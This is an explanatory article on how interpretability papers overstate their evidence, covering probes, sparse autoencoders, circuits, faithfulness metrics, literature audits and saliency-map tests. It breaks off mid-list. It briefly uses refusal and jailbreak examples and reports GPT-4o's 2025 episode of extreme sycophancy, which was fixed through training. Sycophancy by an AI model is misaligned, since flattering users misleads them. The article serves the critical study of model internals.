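# How interpretability papers turn weak evidence into strong claims, and how to judge them

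## Interpretability methods and the evidence offered for them

Interpretability, also called explainability, is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of numerical settings, called weights, that are learned in training rather than chosen by a programmer. Anyone with a copy of a network can print every weight and intermediate value, but these numbers are unlabeled and do not show why the network recommended one job applicant over another. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of an explanation that marks "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important to a hiring recommendation. Such an explanation can reveal a possible bias without anyone having to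 collect data on the applicants' gender. They also warn that false but convincing explanations give people unsupported confidence in a model.

A typical interpretability paper introduces a method, applies it to a network, and reports a number as evidence that the resulting explanations are good. What the number measures depends on the kind of explanation. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and it labels "The plot is thin, but I loved every minute" positive with a probability of 0.95. Researchers could explain that answer in at least five ways. Published studies have tried all five on text, several of them on film reviews, although not all on the same network.

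### Saliency maps

A saliency map gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to the output. For a review classifier, the map would show the review with some words shaded, "loved" darkly and "the" hardly at all. The scores can come from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change to each word's numerical representation would change the output. Another method, LIME, runs the classifier on many altered copies of the review and fits a simple model to the results. Some researchers display the network's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each word when it combines them.

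The usual evidence is a deletion test: remove the words with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting evidence, defined two versions:

- comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
- sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here x is the review, r is the set of highlighted words, and m is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If deleting "loved every minute" lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, comprehensiveness is 0.55, and the words evidently influenced the prediction. A sufficiency near zero means that the highlighted words alone produce almost the same prediction as the full review. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of tokens (words or fragments of words) to the top 50%, to avoid fixing the number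 of highlighted words in advance. On film reviews, the average drop in probability was 0.187 for LIME, 0.142 for gradients and 0.129 for attention, compared with 0.058 for deleting words in random order.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes a review. They record the activations for many reviews, then fit a simple model, often logistic regression, to predict a property such as sentiment from them. The fitted model gives a direction in the space of activations, with positive reviews towards one end and negative ones towards the other. Researchers report the probe's accuracy, normally on examples they did not use to train it.

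"Accuracy" can refer to quite different tests. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted a logistic regression to the adjectives in template film reviews, using the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small. They then tested the resulting direction on ordinary web text and reported 89% accuracy, counting only the tokens in the top and bottom 0.1% along the direction. GPT-4, another language model, supplied the reference labels. This is a fair test of whether the extremes of the direction carry sentiment, which is what they wanted to know, but it doesn't measure the share of reviews that a probe would label correctly.

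High accuracy shows that a property can be read off the activations. Whether the network makes any use of it is a separate matter.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A probe can find only the property that its makers chose beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require that choice. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to reproduce each set of the first network's activations by combining a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary of directions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses dictionaries of 131,000 or more features, of which fewer than 60 are active at a time. In the film review, one feature might be active on "loved" and on similar words elsewhere. A short list of active features, each with a description, then explains the network's state at that word.

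Some of the numbers that papers report for an SAE measure how well it reconstructs the network's activations. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the original activations that the SAE reproduces. To calculate loss recovered, researchers feed the reconstruction back into the network and compare the damage to its predictions with the damage from feeding in zeros. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report both as standard measures in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. An SAE could do well on either even if its features mean nothing to a person.

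For meaning, the field relies mainly on automated interpretability scores, because nobody can read through 131,000 features by hand. Making a score takes three steps, here with the settings that Paulo and colleagues used:

1. Run a large body of text (10 million tokens) through the network and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short passages with the active words marked, and ask for a brief description of what they have in common.
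3. Give the description to a language model acting as scorer, together with further passages, and measure how well it can tell from the description where the feature is active.

The third step has several variants. In simulation, the original one, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature is active on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values, with 0 as chance level. In detection, which is cruder but takes less compute, the scorer reads whole passages and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in each. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are already marked, correctly in some passages and incorrectly in others, and the scorer predicts which passages have correct marks. Papers often report detection and fuzzing scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues,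 2026) does this for detection.

A description can score well on one variant and poorly on the other. For example, a feature might be active on "but" only where a reviewer turns from complaint to praise, yet be described as "the word 'but'". This description would score well on fuzzing, since the marked words are right, but poorly on detection, because many passages contain an ordinary "but" on which the feature is inactive. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. In their examples, a feature described as feminine pronouns and nouns indicating a female presence scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another, with a rambling description that included nouns for people, places, ideas and concepts, scored 0.68 and 0.56.

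They also had people rate 81 descriptions on a four-point scale, from "not related to the text" up to a full account of where the feature is active. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the automated scores loosely follow human opinion. All three measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active, but not what the feature does to the model's output. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation. That effect is easy to describe, but the feature's detection score was only 0.6.

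### Circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that, according to the researchers who found it, carries out a particular behaviour. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as a minimal subgraph of the network's components and connections that together perform a task. The method produces a diagram of these components and connections, usually with a role written next to each component.

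Tigges and colleagues drew such a diagram for film reviews. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which the model continues with a positive word, or a negative one if the adjective and verb are negative. Their circuit has nine attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Some heads pick up the sentiment of the adjective and the verb and write it to the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Other heads read from all three words and carry the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

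Researchers gather evidence for a circuit by changing the model's activations and measuring the effect on its behaviour. In ablation, they remove an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value. In patching, they replace it with the activation from a different input, such as the same review with its sentiment reversed. The paper then reports how much of the model's performance survives when only the circuit is left intact, or how much its behaviour changes when only the circuit is patched. Patching the film-review circuit at the adjective and the verb reversed the model's verdict in 97% of cases and cut the gap between the scores for positive and negative continuations by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction inside those activations reversed the verdict in 58.3% of cases and cut the gap by 54.8%. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the direction accounts for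 most of what the circuit does, and they acknowledge that they have probably missed some of the circuitry.

### Explanations in words

The last kind of explanation is a sentence, such as "The review is positive because the writer loved the film despite its thin plot." A language model can write one for its own answer, or researchers can train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. Papers usually report human ratings of how clear or convincing the sentences are, or how closely they match reference explanations.

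*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* describes how such references were created for one dataset of common-sense questions and, by a closely similar procedure, for a dataset of logical relations between sentences.

The 2022 paper reports that crowd workers on the common-sense questions answered the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" by highlighting the words that justified the correct answer and writing an explanation around them. The task did not involve any network's inner workings, so a generator that matches these explanations well has learned to write like a person justifying the correct answer.

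### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that papers often run together. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model actually reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The text generator above is their own example of plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. (Circuit papers often use "faithfulness" more narrowly, for the share of behaviour that a circuit reproduces.)

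Plausibility is easy to measure by asking people. Faithfulness is harder because, while a film review classifier can be scored against the labels in its test set, nobody has the true explanation of a real network's behavior to compare with. Human judges cannot supply it either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The words people highlight as evidence also do not help when the classifier gets a review wrong. They justify the correct label, while a faithful explanation would have to show what led the classifier to the incorrect one.

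Papers therefore measure something that should be true if the explanation is faithful, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. On the film reviews in ERASER, attention agreed best with the words that people had highlighted, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. In the deletion test, LIME came first by a wide margin and attention came last of the three methods. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention may give plausible explanations that are not faithful. The deletion test also has a weakness, because it treats the contributions of different words as independent. In "The plot is thin, but I loved every minute", how much "thin" counts surely depends on the "but". Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and propose that researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and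 inputs.

### Baselines and claims

A score also needs a baseline for comparison. A null baseline is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find. For example, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on the trained language model BERT with probes on 100 copies with random weights, and finds no layer at which the trained model is statistically distinguishable from the copies. A competing baseline is a method that is simpler or takes less compute, which a new method should beat on the same task. For example, an SAE feature offered as a sentiment detector should do better than a logistic regression on the same activations.

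Even a score that beats both baselines supports only a claim about what it measured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists claims that go beyond the measurement among the field's main failures, such as when a probe can decode a concept and a paper reports that the network computes it. The 89% from GPT-2 small supports the claim that strongly positive and strongly negative words lie at opposite ends of a direction in its first layer. "GPT-2 small uses this direction to judge a review" is a causal claim, so it needs interventions like the patching experiments. "Language models judge reviews this way" would need those experiments on many more models and kinds of review. All three claims could appear in an abstract as "we show that the model does X", and the question for any interpretability paper is when its number justifies those words.

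## What papers claim and how often the evidence falls short

A reader can start checking an interpretability paper by writing its main claim, usually found in the abstract, in one sentence beside what the researchers measured. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a method targets its estimand. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that every interpretability claim should specify its estimand. For example, a probe's estimand is how well a classifier can predict some property from the activations.

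### Four strengths of claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. A descriptive claim summarises what they observed on the inputs they used. A predictive claim extends the observed pattern to other inputs. A causal claim is that changing something inside the network changes its output, and a mechanistic claim also explains how the network gets from input to output. The table applies these four types of claim to an example from Joshi and colleagues, a language model that refuses some harmful requests and complies with others.

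| Strength | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | On these 500 prompts, layer 10 activations differ between refusals and other answers | Measurements on the prompts, a margin of error and a null baseline |
| Predictive | A probe on layer 10 predicts refusals on new prompts | Accuracy on prompts from other sources than the training prompts |
| Causal | Changing layer 10 activations changes how often the model refuses | An intervention, compared with the usual refusal rate and with other interventions |
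| Mechanistic | The model decides whether to refuse by combining two signals in layer 10 | Interventions on each proposed step, and evidence against other mechanisms that would give the same results |

Descriptive and predictive claims both rest on observation, and more observation does not turn them into causal ones. Joshi and colleagues explain why with the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactuals. Write h for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses. A successful probe shows that

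p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

so that knowing the activations changes the probability of a refusal. A causal claim instead compares

p(y | do(h := h̃)) with p(y)

where "do" means that the researchers overwrite the activations with a chosen value h̃ and let the rest of the network run as usual. Suppose that an early layer registers that a prompt mentions weapons, and that this signal travels both to layer 10 and, by a separate route, to the components that produce refusals. A probe on layer 10 will then predict refusals well, but overwriting layer 10 will not change them.

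The counterfactual rung concerns single cases, such as whether a different activation at layer 10 would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its safeguards. Joshi and colleagues also put most mechanistic language on this rung, because phrases such as "the refusal mechanism" imply that there is only one. An intervention shows that some set of components is enough to change the behaviour, but other sets might also be enough.

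The strength of a claim is separate from its scope. For example, researchers may show by intervention that a direction controls refusal on a standard set of prompts. That result is causal, but they may still not know whether the direction would work against a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the safeguards).

### Four ways for the evidence to fall short

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures: estimation error, misspecification, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. An invented but typical sentence from a paper's abstract can have all four: "We show that the model encodes sentiment as a direction in layer 6." Suppose the evidence is a linear probe that correctly labelled 264 of 300 held-out film reviews (88%), and that layer 6 gave the best result of the model's 12 layers.

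Estimation error comes from having a limited sample. With 300 reviews, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 300), about 1.9 percentage points, so the probe's accuracy on reviews of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 92%. Choosing the best of 12 layers on the same 300 reviews also inflates the measured accuracy, since the top layer's score is probably partly luck. Changing the random seed or the collection of reviews would add variation that the formula leaves out. Standard statistical methods address most of these problems.

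Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly. In the sentence, that kind is a single direction. If a more flexible probe reached 97% on the same activations, the layer would hold information about sentiment that no single direction captures, and "as a direction" would be at best incomplete.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. For example, if the critics in this collection mostly liked the dramas and disliked the horror films, a direction for genre would separate the reviews about as well as a direction for sentiment, and the probe's accuracy could not show which of them the researchers had found. To tell them apart, the researchers would need panned dramas and praised horror films, not just more reviews from the same source. Joshi and colleagues give a similar case, in which a supposed "honesty"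 feature may track formality if the honest examples are also the formal ones.

The word "encodes" is too strong for this evidence. Many readers will take it to mean that the model stores sentiment in layer 6 for later use, but the probe measured only whether an outside classifier can recover sentiment from that layer. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a linear probe on layer 6 predicts the sentiment of film reviews from this collection with 88% accuracy.

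The paper expresses the failures in one formula. It treats an explanation e as a simplified stand-in for the network, which has to answer questions about it, such as what the network would output if a certain activation were zero. The explanation's risk is its average error over those questions:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

Here q is a question drawn from a chosen set, and D measures the gap between the two answers. Estimation error arises because researchers can measure L only on a finite sample. Misspecification means the lowest achievable L is still high, and non-identifiability means more than one explanation achieves that lowest value. A mismatch occurs when the chosen questions differ from those the claim answers.

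*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems, because better statistics alone cannot remove it. Mismatch is the easiest for readers to catch, since it often shows in the abstract and the methods section.

### How often researchers test their explanations

Several groups have audited the literature to find out how common weak evidence is. The same check applies to the claims in their audits.

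Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles with words beginning "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, 312 of which introduced a method for explaining a model. Of those 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence (individual examples that look convincing), 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the method.

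A paper can evaluate its explanations quantitatively without testing whether they are faithful. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their term for faithfulness) and coherence (roughly, plausibility). Most papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one or two of these properties, and 73 measured just one, often coherence.

This is the most careful of the audits, but its title search misses papers on saliency maps or probes whose titles lack the search words, and the reviewers did not read appendices, where some authors put their evaluations. The figures are also old. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell and the share with quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

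Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for user studies, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database whose titles or abstracts mention explainable or interpretable AI. A narrower search picked out 253 that also mention testing with people. They read those, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

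That division assumes that the other 18,001 papers contain no human studies, but nobody checked them. To pass the narrower search, an abstract had to have "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" did not pass. Neither did one that said "we evaluated the method with users", because "users" comes after "evaluated". Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate to only 7%, but Nauta and colleagues read papers and found a rate about thirty times Suh and colleagues' original figure. The two rates also cover different kinds of papers. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while the 18,254 include papers in which scientists use explanations to study their own subject, and Suh and colleagues accept that some of these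 need no human evaluation.

The result within the smaller group is more reliable because three people scored each paper. Of the 237 papers that were on topic and used the language of human testing, 109 (46%) did not test their explanations on anyone. Of the other 128, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable.

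The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to the model's answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what they meant by explainability.

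To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 22, or 88%. An error rate of around 12% barely affects the finding that most papers propose new methods, but it could account for the whole result for a rare practice. If no paper had a user study and the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, the survey would report 12%. The check was also too small to show how the errors were spread over the 20 questions. The 56% figure includes every paper that claims a faithfulness test, regardless of how good the test was.

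A missing user study is a fault only in some papers. Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability, which is reasonable for a method meant to help doctors or pilots. But human testing is the wrong test for a claim about faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction implies. Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who worry that user studies favour simple explanations that fit people's expectations over those closer to the network's behaviour.

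### How often the wording outruns the method

Two audits from 2026 compare what papers claim with what their methods can show. In the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state the assumptions that must hold before an experimental result supports a causal claim. In a patching experiment, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate another pathway that is normally inactive. They picked ten papers, several of them well known, on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods, and one person coded them all. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five papers treated a score such as faithfulness or monosemanticity (how far each feature stands for a single concept) as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to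 be true, and three more partly did so. The other two, which kept such scores separate from causal claims, were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that ten hand-picked papers cannot give a rate for the field, so they had two people code 30 papers. They report that none of the 30 had a dedicated section on assumptions. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, not the main text where such a section would appear, so the count would have been zero whatever the papers contained.

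The coders also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it put a score in their place. The number of papers that substituted a score was 19 or 26 out of 30, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure "strengthens rather than weakens" their case for disclosure rules, because it shows how unclear current papers are. It could equally show that the coding rules were unclear, or that abstracts contain too little information. High agreement that papers disclose nothing would surely have supported the proposal too, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against it.

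The audit's descriptions of individual papers also need checking against the papers themselves before anyone cites them. It says that Bricken and colleagues' influential 2023 study of sparse autoencoders attributed behaviour to features "in GPT-2", but that study examined a one-layer transformer. It also faults a 2023 circuit paper for not engaging with an objection that it says other researchers raised in 2024. Neither error affects the audit's general argument that causal claims need stated assumptions.

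The pilot study that Joshi and colleagues report in an appendix is larger and more open about its weaknesses. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers, mostly on the inner workings of language models. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, extracted the claims under human oversight and placed each one on Pearl's ladder twice, once for the method and once for the wording. Probing counts as rung 1, and patching, ablation and steering (adding a direction to the activations to push the output one way) count as rung 2. "Predicts" is rung 1 wording, "causally affects" is rung 2, and "computes", "represents" or "the circuit" is rung 3. The gap score is then

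gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) had a gap above zero, meaning the claim was stronger than its evidence. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they described a patching result as a mechanism, and 23 were two rungs too high. The average gap rate was 0.64 for papers on circuits and 0.35 for applied work, where researchers tend to report how well a system performs and avoid claims about what happens inside the model.

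The 53.5% figure depends on which gaps are counted and which model classifies the claims. Joshi and colleagues got 47.0% when they excluded the 12 gaps that rested only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may just mean "the circuit we found". They also had seven language models classify all 186 claims from the same codebook, and the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5's share was 41.9% with a fixed prompt, well below its result in the original session. All seven models agreed on the strength of the wording for only about a third of the claims, and agreement on this point missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Humans checked 43 claims from 12 papers.

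Joshi and colleagues also classify the word "encodes" in two contradictory ways. Their codebook puts it on rung 3, so when a probing paper says "the model encodes X", the claim counts as two rungs above the evidence. But their checklist for authors, at the end of the same appendix, gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim of association, which a probe can support. Under that reading, some of the gaps between claims and evidence would disappear. The codebook also ignores hedging, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes".

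Joshi and colleagues say the result measures how easily a hurried reader could take a claim too strongly, and warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of the papers they used to calibrate the coding claimed more than its method allowed, that it had fully reverse-engineered an algorithm, yet several groups have since replicated its findings. The exact rate therefore matters less to a reviewer than the habits behind it. Researchers run a probe and write that a model "encodes" a concept, steer a model and write that a direction "controls" a concept, or ablate a component and call it "necessary" without checking whether another component could do the same job.

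### Why claims run ahead of the evidence

Critics of the field mostly start by pointing out that researchers have no true explanation to compare theirs with. Without one, a wrong explanation can keep looking reasonable.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers too often rely on intuition, assuming without checking that a method reflects something real about the network and that the examples they show are typical. Pictures make this worse, because a vivid heatmap gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate, and people judging by eye may pick examples that fit their expectations. Many early studies of saliency maps also lacked a null hypothesis, so it was unclear what result would have counted as a failure.

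Leavitt and Morcos use the bell curve to show how intuition goes wrong. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's activations, nearly all points from a standard bell-shaped distribution lie between 25 and 30 units from the centre, and practically none lie close to it. Most people would expect the points to cluster around the centre, as they do in one dimension. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from another researcher, Huszár, about a hypothetical neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which is the centre of the distribution and looks nothing like static. A researcher who trusted that picture would misdescribe the neuron. Leavitt and Morcos still see a use for intuition, but they want researchers to turn it into a hypothesis and say in advance what result would refute it.

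Some of the causes are not specific to interpretability. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) complains that papers throughout machine learning fail to separate explanation from speculation, and use technical terms with misleading everyday meanings. In the pilot study, for example, one paper showed that editing certain weights changes the facts a model produces, and described the facts as "stored" there, although elsewhere it used the more accurate "mediates". Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that rapid growth has left the field short of reviewers and that researchers have incentives to chase short-term measures of success, but they call the causes uncertain.

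Moshkovitz and colleagues blame the problem on researchers having built methods before they agreed what an explanation was for or how to judge one. They want reviewers to value a well-posed problem or a good evaluation as much as a new method. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About half had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and nearly as many because it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The sample is small and probably over-represents people who like these tools, but it suggests that users put little pressure on researchers to supply better evidence.

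Nobody has tested these explanations directly, though the audits contain a few clues. If authors overstated their results mainly to promote them in the abstract, claims there should be overstated more often than claims in the rest of the paper. Joshi and colleagues found almost no difference, with a gap in 53.3% of the claims from abstracts and 52.9% of the others, which points to habits of language across the field. Lin and Liu found that only two of seven papers on activation patching used a score in place of assumptions, compared with all six on sparse autoencoders. They credit earlier critiques of patching for the difference. This is weak evidence that criticism changes how people write, because the comparison covers only 13 papers, coded from abstracts.

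### The case for leaving the field free

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field against people who dismiss it altogether. Potts wrote it for discussion at a research meeting that the AI companies Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. People once mocked neural networks themselves as a dead end. Potts would like the field to continue in much the same "creative, chaotic" way, with careful theory alongside wild experiments.

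The strongest part of the defence is a list of practical results. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find a better image classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to the transformer design. These cases show that looking inside networks can help improve them. They are weaker evidence that the explanations were right, because a change made for the wrong reason can still improve a model. Potts also counts informal, ad hoc analysis as interpretability, which lengthens the list but makes it harder to credit any particular method.

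Potts conceded that interpretability still had no safety success to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives). As far as the public knows, no circuit or internal analysis played a part. Potts would rely on adversarial testing of behaviour for near-term risk assessments and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

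A related argument is that the field is too young for strict standards. Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss several versions of it: current methods may be too flawed to build foundations on, quick experiments may help practitioners sooner than theory would, and in deep learning the methods came first and the theory is still catching up. They respond to the comparison with deep learning by pointing out that its researchers could see progress when predictions improved on shared benchmarks, while explanation research has no such signal. This reply is convincing for explanations that people are meant to act on, but less so for research on model internals for its own sake, which Moshkovitz and colleagues largely exempt from their criticism.

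The critics and the defenders disagree less than it seems. Potts advises judging interpretability claim by claim, as the audits try to do. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist should not discourage exploratory work, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts research that sets out to generate hypotheses without testing them. That exemption covers researchers who report an odd feature and suggest what it may do, but not those who write "we show that the model does X" on the same evidence.

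## Checking how the metric and the examples were chosen

A number can match the claim it supports and still mislead if researchers picked it from several because it looked good. The same is true of example images and text passages. Readers rarely know which measurements researchers tried and left out, but they can find out how many were available and how much the choice matters. Metrics for saliency maps are a good place to start because researchers have been finding faults in them for years.

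### How deletion and insertion score a saliency map

The deletion test for film reviews removed words. The image version removes pixels, usually until none are left. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a widely used form of it, along with a companion test called insertion. Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map.
2. Starting from the original image, replace the top-ranked pixels with a constant colour such as grey, one batch at a time.
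3. After each batch, run the network on the damaged image and record the probability of the class it originally predicted.
4. Plot these probabilities against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve as the score.

With K equal batches, the area is roughly the average of the recorded probabilities:

deletion score ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

A low score is good, because the probability should drop sharply early on if the map ranks the pixels that matter first. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.90 for "goldfish" to a photograph with four regions, and most of the fish is in region A. If a map ranks the regions A, B, C, D, the probability might fall to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0, for a score of 0.11. With the reverse ranking, it might fall to 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0, for a score of 0.57.

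Insertion works in reverse, starting from an empty or heavily blurred image and adding the most important pixels first, so a high score is good.

The insertion and deletion tests both leave choices to the researcher. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred image but replaced deleted pixels with constant grey, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Researchers also choose when to stop. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue to the last pixel, but some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the image. A map that highlights one decisive spot tends to score well when the test stops early, while a map that covers the whole object may score better over a full run.

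### Retraining after removal

An ordinary classifier isn't trained on photographs with grey holes in them. If covering the fish in grey lowers the probability of "goldfish", the cause may be that the fish is missing or that the picture looks unlike the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues recognized this problem and gave the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background, which a classifier may label a balloon.

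Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from the standard ImageNet collection with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on photographs damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed, so the drop to 0.5% came mainly from showing the network a kind of image it had not been trained on.

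Their benchmark, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network before measuring the loss in accuracy. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the 10% of pixels ranked highest with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered training images, and record its accuracy on the altered test images. They repeat this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, training five networks each time to average out random variation. They also test two controls that do not depend on the network, a random ranking of pixels and a Sobel filter, which marks edges.

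On three large image collections, the basic methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) were no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which each combine 15 noisy versions of a map, were far better. Classic SmoothGrad is the same as SmoothGrad-Squared except that it doesn't square the values before averaging them, yet it did worse than a single map.

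Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each example had 16 features, generated by

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

and the label depended on whether z was above zero. Only the first four entries of a were nonzero, so only four features contained any z. All 16 contained the distractor η, and ε was a little extra noise. The researchers fitted a linear model and deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that contained no z. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as if the order were a good one. With retraining, it held until all 12 were gone.

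This clearly succeeds at identifying which features carry information about the label, but less clearly at identifying which features the original model used. The 12 features reveal η, so a linear model can subtract it from the other four to get a cleaner estimate of z. Deleting the 12 would then remove information that the model uses, and the early fall in accuracy would partly reflect that use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps were meant to explain, but argue that inputs whose removal lowers its accuracy were very likely informative to the original too. Deletion and ROAR estimate different quantities, and a paper on faithfulness should state which one its claims depend on.

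Retraining has its own problems. If several pixels carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone, which is why ROAR removes pixels at several levels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, if a map marks a goldfish exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a fish-shaped hole. The retrained network might still recognise a fish from the hole, and the accurate map would get a poor score. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related metric, ROAD, have a persistent bias linked to how blurry a map is. A high rank on ROAR is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle which map is the most faithful.

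### Changing the result by changing the settings

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, deliberately set out to change the results of deletion tests, using only settings that are common in published work. They varied three of them:

- the number of pixels in each batch (14, 28 or 56 for small images)
- what replaces the pixels (either of two kinds of random noise, or blurring)
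- whether to normalise the map's values first

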